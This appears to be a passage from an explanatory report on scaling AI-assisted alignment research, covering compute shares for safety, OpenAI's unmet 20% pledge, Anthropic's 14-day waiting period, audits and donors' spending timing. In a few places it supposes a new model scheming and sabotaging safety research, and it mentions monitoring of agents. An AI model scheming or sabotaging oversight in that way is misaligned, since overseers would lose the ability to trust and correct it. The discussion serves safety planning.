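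Repeated tests are more informative if they give credit for partial progress. The research task in *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* is based on a 2018 paper about AI debate and requires both coding and conceptual thinking. Models got steadily better at it long before they produced anything a researcher would find useful. A pass-or-fail test would have shown no change for years and then a sudden jump.

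Greenblatt would start before people can be sure that the models aren't scheming, because the models may not be and some of the results may carry over. If a model is clearly scheming, he would put more of the effort into fixing that.

### Groundwork that goes out of date

Hobbhahn expects AI systems as good as the best safety researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He calls this being "bitter-lessoned", after an essay arguing that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods people design by hand. But he argues that preparation only needs to keep safety a few months or years ahead, so that each AI system can help make the next one safer. A test that lasts for one generation of models is still worth building if it finds a fault in time to fix it in the next. The same reasoning counts against spending two years on software that will be useful for six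 months.

Fable 5 already correctly answers 98% of the questions in one of the Conceptual Reasoning Index's three benchmarks, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that the rated arguments will start to lose their value as a test in about August 2027. If the window opens in January 2028, that is several months too early. However, the ratings could still help train models, and researchers can add harder arguments. Cooper and colleagues already look for arguments on which the best AI judges disagree.

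Code and instructions that make up for a weakness in today's models are the most likely to go to waste, because the next model may not have that weakness. Expert judgments and unpublished findings should stay useful longer, as long as AI companies don't train on them.

### Tools that also speed up capabilities

Software for running safety experiments can often run capabilities experiments too, and a company could use a reliable judge of research quality to train agents for either kind of research. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post had kept a proposal for a similar start-up private for this reason. Another warned that automating experimental safety research without its theoretical foundations could start AI self-improvement before anyone has a framework that would still work for superintelligence.

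Greenblatt accepts part of this objection. Making AI more useful in general would clearly speed up AI progress, and he doesn't think it is usually a good use of safety researchers' time. He prefers work on narrower skills, such as philosophy and good judgment. The boundary isn't sharp, though, because a company could use better forecasting and research judgment to choose its capabilities experiments.

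Suppose a tool makes safety research 10% more productive during a six-month window but also speeds up capabilities by 5%, which shortens the window to about 5.7 months. Researchers still get about 5% more safety work done. If the tool instead speeds up both by 10%, they get no more done in the window and have less time before it starts.

Defenders of this work can reply that AI companies already spend heavily on research agents, so a small safety team hardly changes the overall pace. That is probably true of general-purpose tools, but if the companies would soon have built the same tool, the team hasn't helped safety much either. The reply is more convincing for tools such as a test for deception, which companies may neglect and which is less useful for building stronger models. Hobbhahn also suggests giving safety and defense teams access to new technology first, which helps only while they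 keep that head start.

The table gives a rough judgment of how exposed each kind of groundwork is to the two risks.

| Groundwork | Risk of going out of date | Risk of speeding up capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Precise problem descriptions | Medium: agents may learn to write better ones | Low if the problem is specific to safety |
| Benchmarks and held-out tests | High once models approach the top score | Low for faults such as deception, higher for general research skill |
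| Expert-graded arguments | Medium: easy ones stop being useful as tests | Medium: they can train general reasoning |
| Research code and pipelines | High if built around one model's weaknesses | High if they work for any kind of research |
| Records of failed attempts | Medium: old failures may succeed with new models | Low to medium, depending on the subject |
| Practiced reviewers | Low, though they must keep up with new models | Medium: AI companies can hire them for other work |

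A team can sometimes reduce both risks by building less. It could use whatever general research agent the companies sell, rather than write its own, and spend its time on the safety tests the agent has to pass.

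## How can compute and model access be secured for safety work?

A safety team that relies on AI companies' research agents needs permission to use them and enough computing power, or *compute*, to run them. Each company controls both, and decides what share of its compute goes to safety work and how soon safety researchers may use a newly trained model.

Even a small share can be a lot of labor. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building* that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. One percent of them is 300 agents, which working around the clock would put in 7,200 hours a day, the same as 900 people working eight-hour days.

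Early access to new models matters too. Under the earlier rule of thumb, progress grows in proportion to calendar time but only with the square root of the number of workers. Suppose a safety team gets a new model two months into a six-month window, and older models are of little use to it. The team loses a third of its progress, as much as if the company had taken away 56% of its agents for the whole window. To catch up, it would need 2.25 times as many agents for the remaining four months.

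### What safety work gets now

Anthropic has published the clearest figures. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work, and the share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. If Anthropic divided its 30,000 agents in the same proportion, 3,600 would be working on safety.

Those figures cover only one week, July 13 to 20, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. They leave out the compute that serves customers, so safety's share of everything Anthropic runs is smaller. Anthropic acknowledges in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on human expertise. But Anthropic calls its figures conservative, because when work advanced safety and capabilities equally, it counted that work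 as capabilities work.

It is also unclear how much of this compute goes to research. Soni describes the 6% as "safety work", but Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says the 6% to 12% goes to "safety monitoring". Anthropic's monitoring system screens every action its agents take on the platform and examined more than a billion decisions in August. This protects the company now, but no one learns from it how to align the next model. If more of the 12% goes to monitoring, fewer of those 3,600 agents are doing research.

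### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

The best-known promise of compute for safety is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to give its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured so far, over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, even though its total compute budget never came close to 20%. Tech Brew reports that an April 2026 New Yorker article put the team's actual share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

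The pledge was vague enough that OpenAI might have disputed how much compute it owed. One of Fortune's sources, cited by Quartz, said the company never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. A share of 1% to 2% seems to fall short on either reading, but the team had no agreed schedule to cite when OpenAI refused a request.

The words "secured so far" weakened the pledge further. If a company's compute triples every year, a fifth of its initial compute is less than 7% of its total after one year and less than 1% after three. The company could fully keep such a promise and still give safety work almost none of its compute by the time AI systems could do the research.

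Since then, AI companies have been more careful about giving numbers. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the companies plan to use AI for safety but don't say what fraction of their AI or human labor will go to it when AI systems are rapidly improving AI. No leading company seems to have committed to a fraction since that interview. Anthropic's percentages come closest, but they describe a past week and don't commit the company to any future level.

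Cotra thinks the companies' safety plans are most likely to fail because the companies won't redirect much labor to safety. She considers this more likely than alignment turning out to be too hard or the AI systems sabotaging the work. She imagines a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very smart people that puts perhaps 100 of them, or 0.1%, on safety. The same share of the agents on Anthropic's platform would be 30.

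### Why competition squeezes the share late

A company loses ground to rivals when it moves agents from capabilities to safety, and loses it faster once progress speeds up. Suppose a company raises the share of its agents working on safety from 12% to 50%. The share working on capabilities falls from 88% to 50%, and under the square-root rule capabilities progress slows by about a quarter. If the company leads its nearest rival by three months of progress at today's pace, and the rival changes nothing, the lead lasts about a year. If both are moving ten times as fast, the same lead lasts about five weeks.

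That is also when safety labor is most valuable, because the agents are at their most capable and the next generation may be too dangerous to restrain. A company that waits until then to raise the share of compute for safety work has to give up the most to do it.

Cotra also points out that accelerating growth widens gaps. Two companies that both grow at a steady 2% keep the same ratio between them, but if growth speeds up as a company advances, from 2% to 4% to 8%, the company that reaches each stage first pulls further ahead. A company that falls slightly behind may therefore expect never to catch up, which makes even a small sacrifice hard to justify to its investors.

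She recommends starting early because large companies are bad at sudden changes, and she would like safety's share to rise smoothly as AI systems improve. For example, a company could promise safety 12% while AI leads a quarter of its research, 25% when AI leads half, and 50% when AI leads nearly all of it. Each step would be a smaller shock than a jump from 12% to 50% in the middle of takeoff, though the last and largest step would still come when competition was fiercest. She would also like companies to report honestly how they divide their human labor, their use of AI systems and their fine-tuning (further training of existing models) between safety and capabilities.

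Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, suggested a contract under which every company would use half its compute for safety, so that none would lose its position relative to the others. Cotra replied that this would probably raise serious antitrust problems, because competition law limits what rivals may agree to. Wiblin thought lawmakers might make an exception.

### The waiting period

Anthropic plans to favor safety work without promising it a share of compute. On November 30, 2026, its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for legislation.

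Making each model wait a fixed time before it works on its successor is mainly meant to slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. Earlier that month, METR had reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. A fixed wait might help because, according to Ord's analysis of intelligence explosions, the fastest growth requires the time between generations to shrink towards zero. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, even if training takes no time. A wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six.

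The rule covers only capabilities work, so safety researchers can use a new model from the first day. For two weeks, they have better AI labor than the capabilities teams. If Anthropic gave safety all 30,000 agents for that time, they would do 420,000 agent-days of work, which would take the usual 3,600 agents nearly four months.

The waiting period gives safety work priority on the newest model, but it doesn't guarantee any particular number of agents for that work. Anthropic could follow the rule and still leave safety with 3,600 agents while the rest work on capabilities with the previous model.

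First use is also risky because people know least about a new model in its first days, and may not yet know whether it is scheming. If it is, the exemption would let it sabotage safety research before it could do any other research. The safest use of the first two weeks is therefore work that people or older models can check, such as finding security holes or attacking safeguards. A safety team could test the new model at the same time, and give it harder-to-check work only if the test results are good.

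### What counts as safety work?

An exemption for safety work gives a company a reason to define safety broadly. One of Anthropic's current projects shows how hard it is to separate safety work from capabilities work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is strengthening its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to improve alignment. An environment that no longer rewards cheating should make a model more honest, but it may also make it a better programmer. The company's definition of safety would determine whether a new model could start on this work the day it finished training or would have to wait.

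Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, prefer a strict definition of capabilities compute that includes any compute that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic's published figures treat work as capabilities work when it helps both equally, so work that mostly helps safety could still count as safety work even if it makes models somewhat more capable. Dean and Larsen say the exact boundary matters less than preventing anyone from using the exempt compute to advance capabilities much.

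A strict rule would exclude some valuable research, such as the AI judge of research quality discussed earlier, which would help both safety and capabilities. A company could report such mixed work as a third category, so that outsiders could see how much of it there was, and reserve the first-use exemption for work with little effect on capabilities.

Someone also has to check how companies label their compute use. Dean and Larsen want companies to log every job that runs on their chips, including who owns it and which agent started it. AI systems and people would sort the jobs into capabilities and other work. The company would publish the totals regularly, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of around 30 non-capabilities projects picked at random in proportion to their compute. An outside auditor would verify the report. If a tenth of the compute labeled as non-capabilities were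 actually used for capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include some of it about 96% of the time, but the auditor would still have to recognize it from the company's description.

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version would work against a company determined to cheat. They think additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the error is larger than the 4% that goes to non-capabilities research in their example of a company today. Such an audit could confirm that a company had moved half of its compute away from capabilities, but it might not detect that a company had halved its safety research.

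### Moving resources at a threshold

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose moving resources only once there is evidence of serious danger. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for IFP, the think tank behind the security plan discussed earlier, they recommend that the US government help set thresholds for automated AI R&D in advance. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from the riskiest research to other work.

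The thresholds could concern the speed of AI progress or a particular danger. Fist and colleagues give the examples of an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, one that can design and make an effective biological weapon for less than a set sum, and misalignment incidents that together cause a set amount of harm. They hope concrete thresholds will help people who disagree about AI to compromise. Someone who doubts that AI progress will ever accelerate sharply loses little by agreeing to a rule that applies only if it does.

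Fist and colleagues propose that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's center for testing AI and developing standards for it, draft guidelines on how to divide resources between capabilities research and work on monitoring, control and alignment, and how to move researchers and compute without ruining the companies. They don't think AI progress currently justifies such a shift, and they don't ask anyone to commit to one. Crossing a threshold would only trigger "consideration" of it. If officials spent two months considering it, they would use up a third of a six-month window.

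For safety researchers, a bigger problem is where the resources would go. Fist and colleagues would accept their use for safety research, but also for defenses for society in general, new applications and more service to customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, but the share serving customers rises from about 20% to 51%. That takes up roughly 30 of the 46 percentage points freed, and the rest is divided among safety research, safeguards and idle chips. The company would be building dangerous systems more slowly, which is valuable in itself, but safety might gain little labor. A proposal meant to provide AI labor for safety would need to set a minimum share for safety as well as a maximum for capabilities.

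### Researchers outside the companies

Safety researchers at universities, nonprofits and government institutes face the same two problems, and they can't appeal to a chief executive. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that during takeoff a company might keep its best models to itself, or charge outsiders far more than they can pay, because it could use the compute needed to serve them to train more powerful models instead.

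She expects access to be fairly open at first, because the leading companies are close together and need the revenue. If one company pulls well ahead, it can keep its strongest systems secret and release products only slightly better than its rivals'. It also has more room to give its own safety team compute. Competition therefore helps outside researchers get access to new models, but reduces the share of compute that safety teams inside the companies receive.

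Caution about releasing models can also limit access for safety work. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause may well be safer for the public, but while it lasts, outside researchers who rely on buying access fall behind the company's own staff. A company could avoid some of this by giving vetted researchers access before a general release, but it would have to decide whom to trust and might prefer researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it.

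Outside researchers who pay to use a model over the internet can test its behavior or have it write code, but they can't examine its internal workings. They may also have to stop their work if the company changes its prices or terms.

Companies are giving evaluators a different kind of access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises them access to systems and data comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that AI companies are doing good things here but aren't providing the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Even with full access, the evaluators' job would be to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the compute shares. They could find out that safety was getting only 2% of the compute, but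 they still wouldn't be able to run a thousand agents to study alignment.

### Who can break the arrangement?

Safety researchers could try to secure compute and model access through a company's pledge, a contract, a law, or chips that the company doesn't own. Each can fail, but through the actions of different people.

A company can break its own pledge, as OpenAI reportedly did, or rewrite it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third, ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released an ASL-3 model without defining ASL-4 as fully as promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had published the later versions, which do give capability thresholds for ASL-4. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses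 a critic's complaints, including one about a larger change. The third version of the policy dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. The 14-day wait is also voluntary, although Amodei hopes to formalize such steps over time.

A contract gives an outside party the right to complain if a company doesn't provide the compute or model access it promised. Fist and colleagues suggest that CAISI pay for compute for companies' alignment teams, which could let CAISI demand proof that the teams received it. An outside research group could similarly pay for guaranteed use of each new model. But a company can still break a contract and pay damages, and it might do so during takeoff if the compute was worth more than the damages.

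A law can bind every company in a country, which removes much of the competitive pressure. But Cotra doubts that lawmakers could easily require companies to spend half their compute on safety. Regulators would need to know what counts as safety research and might have to question team leaders about their work, which takes more technical expertise than she thinks they have. A waiting period is easier to enforce, because the regulator only has to establish when a company finished a model and what the company did with it next, though companies could still stretch the exemption. Either law would also have to pass, and President Trump rejected the idea of new rules in September 2026.

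Finally, a foundation, university or government could own chips and reserve them for safety work. Many chips are outside the leading developers' control. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half, although their share may rise a lot within a few years. No developer could take the reserved chips away, but the owner would still need models to run on them. It could always use models with public weights. To run the best closed models, it would need the developer's agreement, and the developer may refuse to let the weights leave its own servers for fear of theft.

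| Arrangement | What it could secure | Who can break or undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | A share of compute, or first use of new models | The company, by ignoring or rewriting it |
| Contract | Compute or access for a particular team | The company, if it is willing to pay the penalty |
| Law | A minimum share or waiting period for every company in the country | Lawmakers who repeal it, regulators who don't enforce it, or companies that relabel their work |
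| Independently owned compute | Chips that always work on safety | The owner, by selling or reassigning them; developers can also withhold their models |

A pledge is the weakest of these, but a company can make one immediately and make it harder to break than OpenAI's. Anthropic could promise that at least 12% of the compute for its AI-led research will go to safety research, not counting monitoring, on chips as new as those its capabilities teams use. The share would apply to the compute the company had at the time, so it wouldn't shrink as the company grew. Dean and Larsen want companies to report their compute shares through a channel where false statements are penalized, such as their financial disclosures. Fist and colleagues would encourage companies to publish such figures but wouldn't require it by law. Because Anthropic now has public shareholders, it would run a legal risk if it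 misstated the figure in its financial reports, though it could still openly abandon the promise.

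## Should funders spend now or save to buy AI labor later?

Donors can pay for AI labor themselves and choose when to buy it, though they can't order an AI company to reserve compute for safety. Suppose a foundation has $1 million. It could employ five researchers for a year at $200,000 each. It could buy AI labor now. At the $4 an hour (not counting GPUs) that agents cost in the August 2026 study, $1 million would buy 250,000 hours, or 125 years of full-time work, though today's agents work well only on problems where results can be scored. Or it could invest the money and buy AI labor in the window, when agents should be more capable and may be cheaper.

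### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated how fast funders should spend to maximize the chance that AGI goes well. They treat all safety donors as a single funder, who each year divides its money between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. With their default values, the three stocks change each year as follows:

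change in money = investment returns − spending on research and influence

change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

change in influence = (influence spending)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 × competition factor − 25% of existing influence

The competition factor falls over time as more groups try to influence AI companies, until influence costs 50 times what it did in 2015.

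The exponent of 0.3 is a strong reason not to save everything for the end. Leaving aside interest and the 3% loss, $10 million a year for ten years produces five times as much research as $100 million in a single year. The main reason to wait is investment returns, which Cook and Corlouer assume start at 20% a year and fall toward 8.5%.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and each can partly make up for a lack of the other. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps most in the middle, where the curve is steepest. A funder with little money may do best to save until it can afford to reach that part of the curve, while a rich one should spend enough to reach it immediately. Cook and Corlouer weight each year by the probability that AGI arrives in it, and discount later successes by 2% a year.

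The table gives the approximate share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Median date of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders actually spend no more than 3%. In their model, the best schedule beats a constant 4% a year by 2% to 39%, and the gain is largest when AGI comes early and safety isn't too hard. When they later varied nearly all the inputs at random, the best constant rate was 4% to 6%, and the best schedule with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards.

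Cook warned that he had sometimes spent only five minutes on an input, and several inputs are now out of date. More than half of the $32.3 billion in the wealth estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed weeks after publication. Without his fortune, the growth rate behind the 20% return would have been about 7%. The middle row was based on a forecasting site's median forecast of 2040 for AGI, which many experts now expect much sooner. A lower return and an earlier date both make saving less attractive, but the loss of so much capital makes it more attractive.

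AI labor hardly appears in the model. The closest thing is an optional "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows it is coming and can spend some of its remaining money. Cook and Corlouer suggest that anyone who expects useful AI tools could set high returns to research for this period. They set the returns very low themselves because they expected panic, secrecy and a shortage of people with access to the right systems. In their version, doubling the research money spent after the alarm yields less than 4% more research. If money could buy thousands of competent agents at that point, the returns would be much higher, and so would the value of savings.

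Even so, adding an alarm raised the best rate of spending before it. One likely reason is that each doubling of earlier research makes last-minute research about 23% more productive.

### Dickens's simpler model

Michael Dickens built a much smaller model for *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* It has six inputs: the starting capital, the return on it, the median date of AGI, the median amount of research needed to make AGI safe, and the uncertainty in each median. Donors decide each decade how much to spend. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before they have paid for enough research. Otherwise, everyone survives and the donors can use their remaining capital.

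| Median date of AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI hasn't arrived |
| Around 2050 | A peak of 3% a year |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

In both models, funders should spend faster when AGI is close, but Dickens's spending rates are far lower than Cook and Corlouer's. One reason is that leftover money has value in his model. In an earlier draft it had none, and the best schedule was sometimes to spend the entire budget at once. Another is that his donors can turn any sum into research instantly, so they lose nothing by buying a lot of it late, whereas Cook and Corlouer's funder gets poor returns from spending a lot in a short time.

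That assumption was unrealistic for human researchers. In a discussion below the post, Dickens noted that people can save labor only by turning it into money and later back into labor, which fails if there aren't enough talented people to hire. AI labor could make it much easier to turn the money back into labor. A donor in 2028 wouldn't have to find and train 1,000 researchers if they could rent 1,000 agents that did the same job.

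Neither model includes a period when a dollar suddenly buys far more research than before, so neither can show whether funders should save for one. The answer depends largely on what AI labor will cost.

### The falling price of the same work

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how the price of reaching a given benchmark score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. On science, mathematics and programming tests, it fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. They attribute a factor of about three to better algorithms and most of the rest to cheaper hardware and more competition.

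Price declines varied widely around the average. On the science test, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The programming test, which is closest to what research agents do, had so few data points that the results are consistent with no price decline.

Suppose the price of a fixed piece of AI work does fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Leaving interest aside, a donor who waits a year can buy 5 to 10 times as much of it. Waiting is better if

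chance that the money can still be used well × fall in price > 1

so the chance only has to exceed 10% to 20%. After two years of falling prices, it would only have to exceed 1% to 4%. On this reasoning, almost nobody should buy AI labor today.

The calculation overstates the case for saving. It gives a result next year the same value as that result now, but a test that would have caught a fault in this year's models may be useless for next year's. It also assumes that ten times as much work is worth ten times as much. The table shows how the break-even chance changes.

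| Assumption | Price falls 5-fold | Price falls 10-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to the work, and delay costs nothing | 20% | 10% |
| A year's delay halves the value | 40% | 20% |
| Value grows with the square root of the work | 45% | 32% |
| Both of these | 89% | 63% |

Other funders will also pay the lower price. If the price falls tenfold and they spend as much as before, both they and the donor can buy ten times as many hours. Under the earlier labor model's logarithmic assumption, each hour is then worth a tenth as much, so the donor gains nothing by waiting. Under that assumption, the value of waiting depends on how much money others will be spending.

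The price drop also applies only to work that models can already do. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models are larger and reason at greater length. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 for each open research question, and at that rate $1 million would pay for 333 projects. If the cost of frontier work rose threefold a year for two years, the same sum would pay for 37 projects, and if it rose 18-fold a year, only one. Benchmark costs may be a poor guide to research costs, but a donor who needs frontier models shouldn't count on them being cheap.

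Funders still have a good reason to save for frontier work, because they can't buy some of it yet. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at their questions without using up their budgets. If a later model can answer such questions, even one project at a very high price could be worth more than 333 failures.

### Patel's argument that compute will get dearer

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that AI chips will cost more to rent as models improve. If an H100, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, could do the work of a software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current wages. That is about 15 times the spot price, the price of renting a chip without a long contract.

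Patel points out that Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year, while the leading companies' compute only triples. If both trends continue, the companies must earn much higher margins, use more of their compute to serve customers, or pay more for compute. He doubts that margins can rise enough, and the companies don't want to take compute away from training, so he expects higher compute rents to make up much of the difference.

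Supply can't easily catch up with demand. Patel breaks the yearly tripling of compute into a factor of 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from production capacity that AI takes from phones and other devices. He expects that last source to start running out by the end of 2027. Without it, compute would grow only about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from rougher data, estimating that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing about 3.4-fold a year while demand appears to be growing about tenfold.

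Patel wrote the post in two hours as an experiment and raises some objections himself. If there were ten million more software engineers, each might be worth less than one is today. People have often predicted shortages that inventors and markets then relieved. A reader pointed out that much valuable work, such as drug trials, has to wait for physical processes, so an AI doing it couldn't earn a human salary around the clock. Another reader thought cheap Chinese models with public weights would keep prices down.

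Higher compute rents would cancel out the savings from better algorithms only if rents rose at least as fast as algorithms improved. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the same work will need a ninth of the compute in two years and would cost a ninth as much at today's rents. If rents rose 15-fold over those two years, the work would cost about 1.7 times as much as now, and the donor would have done better to buy it today.

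### Reserving compute as an investment

If Patel is right, a foundation that wants AI labor in 2028 should secure the chips before demand rises. Recent prices give him some support. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a run on GPUs in early 2026. According to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*, a one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. A foundation that signed in October would have got 38% more computing time per dollar than one that signed in March. IntuitionLabs found further price increases at several providers between August and October 2026.

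But prices can also fall. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reported that H100 rents had dropped from $8 an hour to about $3 in roughly a year. Price changes also differ by chip generation. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) found that between October 2024 and November 2026 the median rent for the newest GPUs rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour. For the H100's generation it rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and for older chips it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These figures are rough because the mix of listings changes from month to month, but chips bought today will be a generation or two old by 2028.

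Computing time also can't be stored. A one-year contract signed in 2026 runs out before a window in 2028, so the foundation would need a contract that starts later, or would have to buy chips and rent them out in the meantime. An advantage of owning chips is that they gain value when AI labor does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an hour on the foundation's chips will be worth 15 times as much in the window, and a 90% chance that it will be worth 40% less. The average is about twice today's value, but the foundation will probably lose money. That may be acceptable for part of a reserve. The foundation would still need permission to run a good model on the chips.

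Shares in AI companies also tend to rise when AI does well, and funders can hold them without a data center. Much of the money expected to fund safety work is already in such shares. But TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that a fall in AI valuations would shrink the budget for outside scrutiny just as the need for it grew.

### What funders did in 2026

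Coefficient Giving, the field's best-known funder, chose to spend now. Called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that work expects the 2026 total to exceed $1 billion. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

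Coefficient Giving also made decisions faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient Giving encourages the organizations it supports to ask for more, including larger compute budgets and salaries high enough to compete for talent.

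Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying mainly because powerful AI may arrive within a few years and much more philanthropic money may be on its way. Organizations need calendar time to hire and plan, so it considers money they receive today worth more than money that arrives in two years. It says the main limit on its work is its own staff's time. If so, a higher spending target wouldn't achieve much until it had hired more people to judge proposals.

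In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution. The nonprofit was founded in June and is led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. Resolution plans to combine human researchers with AI labor on alignment theory and rigorous experiments. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it will pay for model use and GPUs, but not for large training runs. Resolution receives $108 million outright, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute it needs.

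*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a member of Apollo Research, calls for projects that can each spend more than $100 million on compute or model use, as long as the AI labor helps safety more than capabilities. At $4 an hour, $100 million buys 25 million agent-hours. If people spent one hour reviewing every 100 hours of agent work, the project would need about 125 full-time reviewers for a year, in a field of only several hundred people. A funder who wants to buy that much AI labor, whether now or during takeoff, has to start paying for reviewers well beforehand.

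### Is it worse to give too early or too late?

Supporters of fast giving argue that donors lose more by giving too late than too early. A donor who gives too early misses some investment returns and some of the fall in AI labor prices. By the time a late donor gives, the organization it would have funded may not exist, promising researchers may have taken other jobs, or politicians may have settled their positions. New groups also can't build a track record in the last few months. Giving too early is easier to correct, because later donors can replace the money but can't go back and fund work in 2026.

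An expected increase in donations strengthens this argument. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, TNW reports. His estimate assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI go public, and it covers all causes, not just AI safety. If the new money raised annual safety spending from $1 billion to $5 billion, then under the logarithmic assumption a dollar saved until that point would be worth a fifth as much as a dollar spent now, regardless of the price of AI labor. The blog post *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) applies this reasoning to its author's own donations. He usually gives away half of his income and was considering dipping into his savings to give more that year.

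The best case for a reserve starts with the risk that this money doesn't arrive. AI shares could crash, or new foundations could take years to hire staff and find projects. If AI companies cut safety's share of compute during takeoff, as Cotra fears, donors' savings could pay for some of the missing labor. Savings would be most useful if new models could suddenly do conceptual work that today's AI systems can't do at any price. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder that can spend just 10% of its money in the six months after a fire alarm does 36% better than one that gets no alarm.

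A reserve of that kind is useless if the donor can't spend it in time. Cook and Corlouer assumed that only 10% would be available because funders might doubt the alarm, hold assets they couldn't sell quickly, or face slow transactions. Even Resolution's grant, which was fast for its size, took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, nearly a quarter of a six-month window. Donors can do much of this work beforehand by choosing recipients, agreeing on what would trigger payment, and keeping enough cash to pay at once. The conditional $52 million for Resolution already works somewhat like this, since Coefficient Giving has vetted the team and the money goes to them once they can use it.
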